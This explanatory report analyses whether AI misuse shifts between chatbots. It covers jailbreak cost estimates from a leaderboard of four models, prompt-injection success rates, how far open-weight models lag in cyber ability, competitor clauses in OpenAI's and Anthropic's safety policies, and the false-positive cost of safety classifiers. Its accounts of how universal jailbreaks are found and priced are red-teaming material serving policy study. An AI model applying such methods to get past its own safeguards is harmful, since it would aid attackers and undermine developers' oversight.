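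The third attacker pays to break A whatever B's developer does, because the extra fifth of uplift is worth $20,000 to them. The second attacker originally chose B because it was cheaper to break. Once B costs the same as A, they choose A, the more capable system, and get more help than before. The same happens with anyone who values full uplift at between $14,000 and $69,700. Strengthening B deters everyone below that range, but a regulator worried about well-funded attackers would have to strengthen A as well.

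The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Harm may not rise in step with uplift.** The missing fifth could be the one step that a novice can't manage alone, or a refinement that the attacker doesn't need.
- **Attackers don't know *u* and *c* in advance.** They learn by trying, and each failed attempt takes time and gives a company's monitoring another chance to notice them.
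- **Costs change.** One person can pay $14,000 to find a jailbreak and then publish it, so that others pay almost nothing. The cost can rise again too, since developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.
- **An attacker can use both systems.** B might answer the openly dangerous questions while A does the harmless-looking parts of the same project.

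It also leaves out honest users, who bear the burden of any safeguard. And it assumes the two developers decide independently, although some companies' safety policies let them respond to what rivals do.

### What it costs to get past four models' safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), provides estimates of *c* for real systems. It tested four leading models with the same 1,500 jailbreaks, built by combining 67 known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

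The researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area, because testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much. They tested those that worked on at least half of the eight on 24 new requests, and then tested the ones that passed on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
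|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, about 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The random-search costs therefore probably overstate what a skilled attacker with the same tools would need to spend.

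The figure of $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so they estimated the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend if one exists. A different method might be cheaper. The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, describes it as a minimum bar, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

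More persistent testers have broken strong safeguards. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. One model took about ten minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies attributed most of the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A strict safeguard raises *c*, but a determined attacker may still break it.

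Which system is weakest also depends on what the attacker wants. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed similar or rose. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to break a single model on a narrow set of biological requests, but ten minutes on other harmful requests. So someone seeking help with a pathogen and someone seeking help with a cyberattack might use different systems.

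Ranking models by simple refusal rates can give yet another order. In SecureBio's July test, which used plain questions, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 249 for Gemini. The orders may differ partly because SecureBio included questions about research with legitimate uses, whereas FAR.AI chose requests with few or no such uses. A person who only asks plainly may get the most help from a model that resists jailbreaks well.

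The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend. In a sample that people checked, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher, but errors of this size could not explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

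The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help, which is a more serious limitation for the question of displacement. Because they estimated *c* but not *u*, their results show that an attacker could save a lot of money by choosing Grok over Claude, but don't show how much uplift that attacker would give up.

Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others, and said that Google uses several layers of protection. The point about severity is fair, but a jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests about weapons or cyberattacks is hard to dismiss as trivial. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the newly merged company behind Grok, did not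 respond to a request for comment.

All four developers have released newer models since July. When the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI risks in December, large gaps remained, but the ranking had changed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Prompt injection usually targets an honest user's AI system, so this result doesn't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

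### A minimum standard for the weaker systems

FAR.AI published its results with a proposed baseline, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 covers a set of widely accessible jailbreak techniques and their combinations. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

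Timm and colleagues argue that every frontier developer could meet the standard, because several companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. They recommend combining filters on requests and answers with monitors that check a model's written reasoning and internal activity, because one layer may catch a dangerous request that another misses.

In the earlier calculation, such a standard would make system B harder to get past and would give A's developer no reason to weaken its own safeguard. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing. Gleave thinks voluntary commitments are not enough and wants standards imposed from outside.

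But the standard covers only dangerous requests. A company could pass by blocking nearly all of chemistry and biology, which would protect the public but greatly hinder students and scientists. A regulator that adopted the standard would need a second minimum for how many harmless requests the system answers, like the one proposed earlier for the chat app.

Open-weight models are harder to bring up to the standard. FAR.AI tested only models that companies run on their own servers, where the developer can keep a filter on. If every hosted model met the standard, the best open-weight model would become system B, and raising its *c* would be nearly impossible.

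### What policing studies suggest about displacement

Criminologists have tested a similar claim about policing. If officers concentrate on one street, burglars might move to the next, leaving total crime unchanged. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed evaluations of this kind of policing and concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable". They thought it more likely that crime would also fall in the surrounding area, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

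Kate Bowers and Rob Guerette, who helped write the review, had already examined displacement in a 2009 article. They described a range of outcomes, from so much crime moving that the policing achieves nothing to nearby places becoming safer too. Later research suggested that displacement is rarely total.

A strict safeguard is more valuable if only some of the attackers it turns away move to another system than if all of them do. Suppose system A's safeguard turns away 100 attackers and 60 of them move to system B, which gives each of them 80% of the uplift A would have given. Their total uplift equals that of 48 people with full access to A. If all 100 moved, it would equal that of 80. The safeguard has no effect on total uplift only if everyone moves and B is just as useful as A.

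The policing studies can't show what share of AI misuse moves to another system, because moving is much easier for an AI user than for a burglar. A burglar has to travel and learn an unfamiliar neighbourhood, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. A terrorist group may also be more persistent than a typical burglar. These differences suggest more displacement in AI than in policing, although an attacker who needs a jailbreak may have to start again with each new system.

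One AI system's safeguards could also reduce misuse of other systems (diffusion of benefits). A person who gets a refusal from one chatbot might give up, either because they assume the others will refuse too or because they take the refusal as a warning. But nobody has measured how often this happens.

Movement of misuse between systems would be difficult to measure because each AI company sees only its own users, whereas the police can count burglaries on the next street. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's misuse reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, noting that sophisticated attackers may choose other systems to avoid the company's monitoring. A fall in misuse after Anthropic tightened a safeguard could mean that attackers had given up or that they had moved to another system.

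Offenders can also change their target, their method or the type of crime. If a chatbot refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person might turn to explosives, or use textbooks instead of AI. A study of rival chatbots alone would miss both changes.

Companies could learn more by sharing data. When Gemini began refusing many more dangerous biology questions in summer 2026, other developers could have checked whether their own systems received more of these questions. An increase soon afterwards would have been better evidence of displacement than a count of the people misusing each system.

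### Which systems attackers have used

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks with AI tools had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using software designed to test an organization's defences, which they combined with cheap, efficient open models, or were buying access to AI systems from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

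This shows that attackers use routes with weak safeguards, but not that stricter systems had refused their requests. Open models are also cheap and private, so an attacker might choose one even if every company's chatbot answered everything. A worse attack would raise the same problem. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. Even if he is right, investigators would have to find out whether the attacker had tried a stricter system first.

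The trade in resold access suggests that open models don't meet every attacker's needs. Some attackers evidently found access to someone else's service worth buying, perhaps because the models were better or because running their own was inconvenient. Resale can also undermine a company's access rules, since the company may see an approved customer's account but not the person using it. Checking who uses an account may therefore matter as much as a stronger filter in stopping these attackers.

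The attacks were mostly simple. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that search for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try weak passwords. The agency said the main change was speed, and that the attackers were not exploiting new vulnerabilities. Many models can probably help with this kind of work about equally well, as in the case with equal uplift. A stricter safeguard on the most capable model would do little to prevent these attacks, and much less than better passwords would.

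Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violent attacks in north-east Nigeria. This range is consistent with people trying several systems or using whichever they already know, but not with all misuse moving to the system with the weakest safeguards.

### How far behind open-weight models are

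Because developers can't enforce safeguards on downloaded copies, the ability of the best open-weight model sets a limit on what safeguards elsewhere can prevent. Researchers express the difference as a lag, the number of months since the best closed models had the same ability. The available estimates concern cyberattacks:

| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, for most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
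| Lyptus Research, 2026 | About 5.7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two kinds of test the UK institute used. On 70 separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it was about seven months behind. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it came from fewer scenarios, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

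Epoch AI's later estimate comes from a different index, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the lag has grown again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on that index.

A six-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured how long human experts would need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best closed models, that time was about three hours and had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about one doubling period behind, so on this trend they could handle tasks about half as long. An attack that takes an expert one hour is within reach of both, so this does not mean that *u* = 0.5.

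The difference in capability also varies by task. In an evaluation that Lawfare describes, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. A strict safeguard on a closed model is more useful against attempts to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, because an attacker who switches to Kimi loses more capability there.

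Some serious attacks are already possible with a model that lags behind the leading ones. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Even if a closed model had refused this work, anyone willing to download GLM-5.3 and spend that much could still have done it.

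A safeguard on a new ability therefore gives defenders time. In cybersecurity, companies may have four to seven months, if the lag stays the same, to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. The UK institute warned that companies have less time as the lag shrinks. These estimates are no guide to biological weapons, because they measure only cyber ability and because society can't prepare for a new pathogen by updating software.

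## Company safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, a term that ties the company's safeguards to those of other developers. Such a clause can let a company loosen a safeguard that a rival lacks, or require it to catch up with a rival that does more. OpenAI's clause allows loosening. Anthropic's policy includes commitments to catch up, as well as rules for proceeding with a risky model partly because other developers already pose similar risks.

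### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's clause is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it.

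The clause applies when another frontier developer has a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The company reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area of capability, so a rival's weak biology filter would not justify loosening protection against cyberattacks. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release such a model, but the framework also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it.

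OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, which means showing that the rival's model is capable enough and that its safeguards are weaker. Outside tests can help with the safeguards. For example, FAR.AI's July comparison found many universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Claude. Capability is harder to confirm because a fair test requires a model with its safeguards off, and a company can rarely get a competitor's model in that state. An open-weight model would be easiest to check because OpenAI could download it and run its own tests.

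OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, but the framework sets no notice period, so the acknowledgement could come on the day the safeguard changes.

The adjustment must also not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The framework doesn't define "meaningfully", and OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

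Finally, OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is. This stops it from just matching a lax rival's safeguards, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet the condition with very weak ones. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions applies to this judgement, so as rivals release more dangerous models, weaker safeguards could come to seem sufficient without any announced adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which would give outsiders some chance to notice such a change.

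The capability thresholds are more stable than the jailbreak severity scales because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's latest release therefore can't make a dangerous model look harmless by these measures, as it could under the severity scales.

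### An example with three companies

Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and outside testers score their safeguards from 0 to 10. Companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. Company C scores 3, which is low enough that A and B may lower their own safeguards, as long as they stay more protective than C. If scores are whole numbers, the lowest A and B can go is 4.

| Company | Score now | Score if A and B loosen as far as they can |
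|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | About 3.7 |

A and B can both truthfully say they are still safer than C. If C later drops to 1, they can drop to 2.

The condition about overall risk could prevent this. Suppose that 100 people a year try to misuse each company's model, and that each point on the scale stops 10% of attempts. The result depends on how many of the people A and B turn away then try C:

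| What people do after A or B stops them | Successful misuse at scores of 10, 8 and 3 | Successful misuse at scores of 4, 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives up | 90 | 190 |
| Everyone tries C | 216 | 246 |

If everyone gives up, loosening the safeguards more than doubles successful misuse, and OpenAI's condition should clearly rule it out. If everyone tries C instead, successful misuse still rises by about 14%, because even C's weak safeguards stop three in ten people. So the claim that misuse will move to a laxer system is not enough to satisfy the condition.

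The companies might still get around OpenAI's condition by acting one at a time. If everyone who is turned away tries C, B's move from 8 to 4 raises successful misuse from 216 to 228, or less than 6%. A's later move raises it to 246, or about 8% more. Each company could call its own increase too small to be meaningful, although the combined increase might be meaningful. The condition would prevent this more reliably if OpenAI had to consider how rivals with similar clauses were likely to respond.

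### Whether OpenAI's rewrite kept the clause

OpenAI said in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, and that it would involve outside organizations. It published no new wording at that point and didn't mention the competitor clause.

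On 1 September OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the framework of April 2025, in which OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra therefore seems to have reached the threshold before the update. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews and a requirement for stronger evidence that models behave as intended.

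The April 2025 clause therefore still appears to be in force in early December 2026. In May, when OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). That description makes it less likely that OpenAI dropped the clause without notice. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause in the rewrite.

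### Anthropic's two lists

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps this structure and appears to be the latest.

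Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each level of capability, what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ little for models that could help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, whatever other companies do, and it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation as well.

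The lists differ more for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic plans to apply the same level of protection to more uses of the model and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded group should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic treats this standard as a goal and says it can't commit to the industry-wide list on its own.

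Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each developer acting alone may be unable to produce the result that all of them want. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops to build better safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protection set the pace. The careful company also loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. A promise to stop could therefore leave the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

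The argument depends on a prediction about a situation that Anthropic acknowledges had not yet arisen but considers likely enough to prepare for. It also depends on the assumption that the safety research and influence a careful company keeps by continuing are worth more than the extra speed it adds to the race, which a company has an obvious interest in believing about itself.

The argument is also stronger for some safeguards than for others. A company that stopped all development for a year could lose its place among the leaders. One that runs a biology classifier loses some customers and uses some computing power, but it can still develop better models. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference, since the company promises to keep its existing biological safeguards whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between safeguards, so it could apply to a misuse filter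 that would be easy to keep.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic added a set of commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix to version 3.0, and they remain in version 3.4:

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
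| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

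A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't qualify for that reason alone. The two promises to delay therefore don't currently apply to most questions about chatbots and refusals.

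In version 3.4, Anthropic changed the definition so that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that progress in that case might continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. This technical change also narrowed the circumstances in which Anthropic must delay.

The promises could soon matter more. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's filing to list on the stock market. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, though it had not found that any current model had done so. It was also considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

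Even then, neither promise to delay would cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. This case worries critics most, and the company has kept its freedom to act in it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. A right to pause is useful, but outsiders can't hold the company to it because it isn't a commitment.

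### How one lax company affects each clause

The three invented companies show how differently the clauses work. Suppose B has Anthropic's policy instead of OpenAI's clause, all three companies have highly capable models, and a score of 7 or more means a company can make a strong argument for safety. A scores 10 and C scores 3. Because C falls short of 7, B doesn't have to match its competitors under the second scenario, even though A has shown that a score of 10 is possible.

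If C improved to 7, B would have to match its competitors' overall safety and delay its models until it did. Anthropic doesn't specify what matching means when competitors differ, but a strict reading would require B to match A's 10. By staying lax, C can therefore keep B from having to improve, unless C has no highly capable model and is unlikely to have one soon.

General upleveling would still apply. If A had a better classifier that B could install at a similar cost, B would have to make a serious effort to match it, regardless of what C did. But B could release its next model before finishing the work.

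C's weakness has a worse effect under OpenAI's clause, which could let the average fall from 7 to about 3.7. Under Anthropic's scenarios the average stays at 7, because B gets no permission to loosen its safeguards and has less obligation to improve them.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy allow the company to cite competitors' risks as a reason to go ahead. If it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may argue that its models add relatively little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

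These rules are weaker than OpenAI's conditions in some ways. Anthropic promises to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly increasing risk, but it doesn't promise to stay more protective than the competitor, or to go ahead only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Its procedure is more demanding, however, because two bodies must approve a decision that OpenAI would leave to its leadership under board oversight. Anthropic must also acknowledge that its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total, so it can't use a comparison with rivals to suggest that a model is safe.

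### Other developers' policies

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reserved more freedom than OpenAI did. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It didn't attach OpenAI's conditions about overall risk or staying more protective.

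Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from early 2025, made the comparison earlier, in its risk thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If people could already cause the same harm with other tools, the model might never reach the threshold, and Meta would have no stricter safeguard to loosen. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that a risk must be "net new" compared with existing tools, but OpenAI gives 2021 as an example date for the comparison. Without a fixed date, each new model could make the next one seem less unique.

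### Why a company might make its promises conditional

In summer 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that two companies each choose strict or lax safeguards. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the first company and then for the second:

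| | Second company strict | Second company lax |
|---|---|---|
| First company strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company gains at least one point by being lax, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. The public may do much worse, and the table doesn't include its losses.

If the first company promises to be strict no matter what, the second still does best by being lax, and gets 4. But if the first convincingly promises to be strict only when the second is, the second gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax, so it does better by being strict. A conditional promise can therefore achieve more than an unconditional one, which is the best theoretical argument for policies like Anthropic's.

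A safety policy that depends on competitors works only if each company can see what the others are doing and believes their promises. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario in its policy applies. If every company waits for strong evidence that its competitors are safe, none of them has to act. With more than two companies, one that stays lax whatever the others do can prevent the rest from adopting the stricter standard.

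Anthropic hopes its example will solve the problem of going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to adopt it. He asks new employees who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. He writes that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead.

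There is some evidence that competition can lead companies to take safety more seriously. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to show more concern for safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. However, both had recently had incidents with their own models, which may explain this concern better than competition. A company may also copy the practices that impress recruits and neglect others that matter more but attract less attention.

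### What critics object to

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, among the critics. One possible objection is that OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival sets no minimum for either company's safeguards.

Tegmark later criticized Anthropic's new policy on different grounds, arguing that AI companies had delayed regulation for years and so helped create the race that they now say leaves them no choice. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that he told Axios the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. The collective action argument could still be true whoever caused the problem, but his criticism makes a company's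 efforts to get binding rules a fair test of whether it makes that argument sincerely.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's position on AI legislation, included version 3 in a list of decisions that he thought contradicted the company's reputation for caution. He objected that it had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for caution, including very strict filtering of biology questions, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for the sake of safety. They don't resolve Calvin's objection, because outsiders can't predict from past sacrifices when the company will make the next one, which the earlier commitments were meant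 to let them do.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also doubts that the benefits of leading by example outweigh the harms. He argues that if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, pulling others up to them achieves little, while its rapid progress encourages everyone to go faster. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set a good example without being in first place. How persuasive this criticism is depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the leading models will be even with Anthropic's safeguards, which is also where Amodei and his critics disagree most.

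They agree more about the remedy. Anthropic concludes in its policy that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. In an open letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. On 30 November OpenAI called for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability, partly so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

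A rule binding every developer would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause. In the example, a legal minimum of 7 would force C to improve and stop A and B from loosening their safeguards to 4. It would also give B the evidence about its competitors that Anthropic's second scenario requires.

### Whether any company has used its clause

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and its main safety announcements since August have described stricter controls. It paused some of its research in August and September, and it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards. These decisions show that the company doesn't always loosen its standards when it could cite a less strict competitor, but not what it would do if a competitor took many of its customers, when it would be most tempted to use the clause.

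Anthropic's position is less certain. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute and Tegmark criticized the company at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself. But the activated part may not be one of the commitments in Appendix A, because a sufficiently advanced model can also trigger requirements unrelated to competitors, such as a new analysis of its risks or an outside review of a heavily redacted report.

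## What it costs to extend a safeguard across a company's products

A company that extends a safeguard pays for computing and for the engineering each product needs. False positives block some harmless answers, and users lose privacy if the safeguard depends on stored records or proof of age. These burdens vary a great deal between safeguards, so they can be small in one case and make extension hard to justify in another.

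### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones when serious misuse is rare. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would stop 95 harmful requests a day and block about 500,000 harmless ones, or roughly 5,300 for each harmful one stopped.

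Catching more harmful requests barely changes this ratio. If the classifier caught 99% of them, it would still block about 5,050 harmless requests for each harmful one. Halving the false positive rate would halve the ratio.

Now suppose the company extends the classifier to a weaker model that gets the same traffic but whose answers give an attacker a tenth as much uplift. The classifier blocks just as many harmless requests, but each harmful request it blocks prevents only about a tenth as much harm. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done when the strong model answers one harmful request.

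| Model and false positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Units of harm prevented | Harmless requests blocked per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 0.5% | 500,000 | 95 | 5,300 |
| Weaker model, 0.5% | 500,000 | 9.5 | 53,000 |
| Weaker model, 0.05% | 50,000 | 9.5 | 5,300 |

Preventing a unit of harm costs ten times as much on the weaker model, unless the company can make the classifier ten times more precise. That cost halves if attackers turned away from the strong model send another 100 harmful requests to the weaker one.

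The total also depends on how much each false positive costs the user. If each one takes up ten cents' worth of time, the classifier on the strong model costs users about $530 for each harmful request it stops. If each one costs $10 because it interrupts paid work, the total is about $53,000. Even $53,000 may be worth paying to prevent an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify for preventing petty fraud.

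### How the cost of Anthropic's classifiers has fallen

Anthropic has published error rates for its Constitutional Classifiers and figures on how much computing they use. The classifiers are meant to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with, and uses it to generate artificial training examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals.

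Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype of the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. The research paper of the same name (2025) reports that an improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

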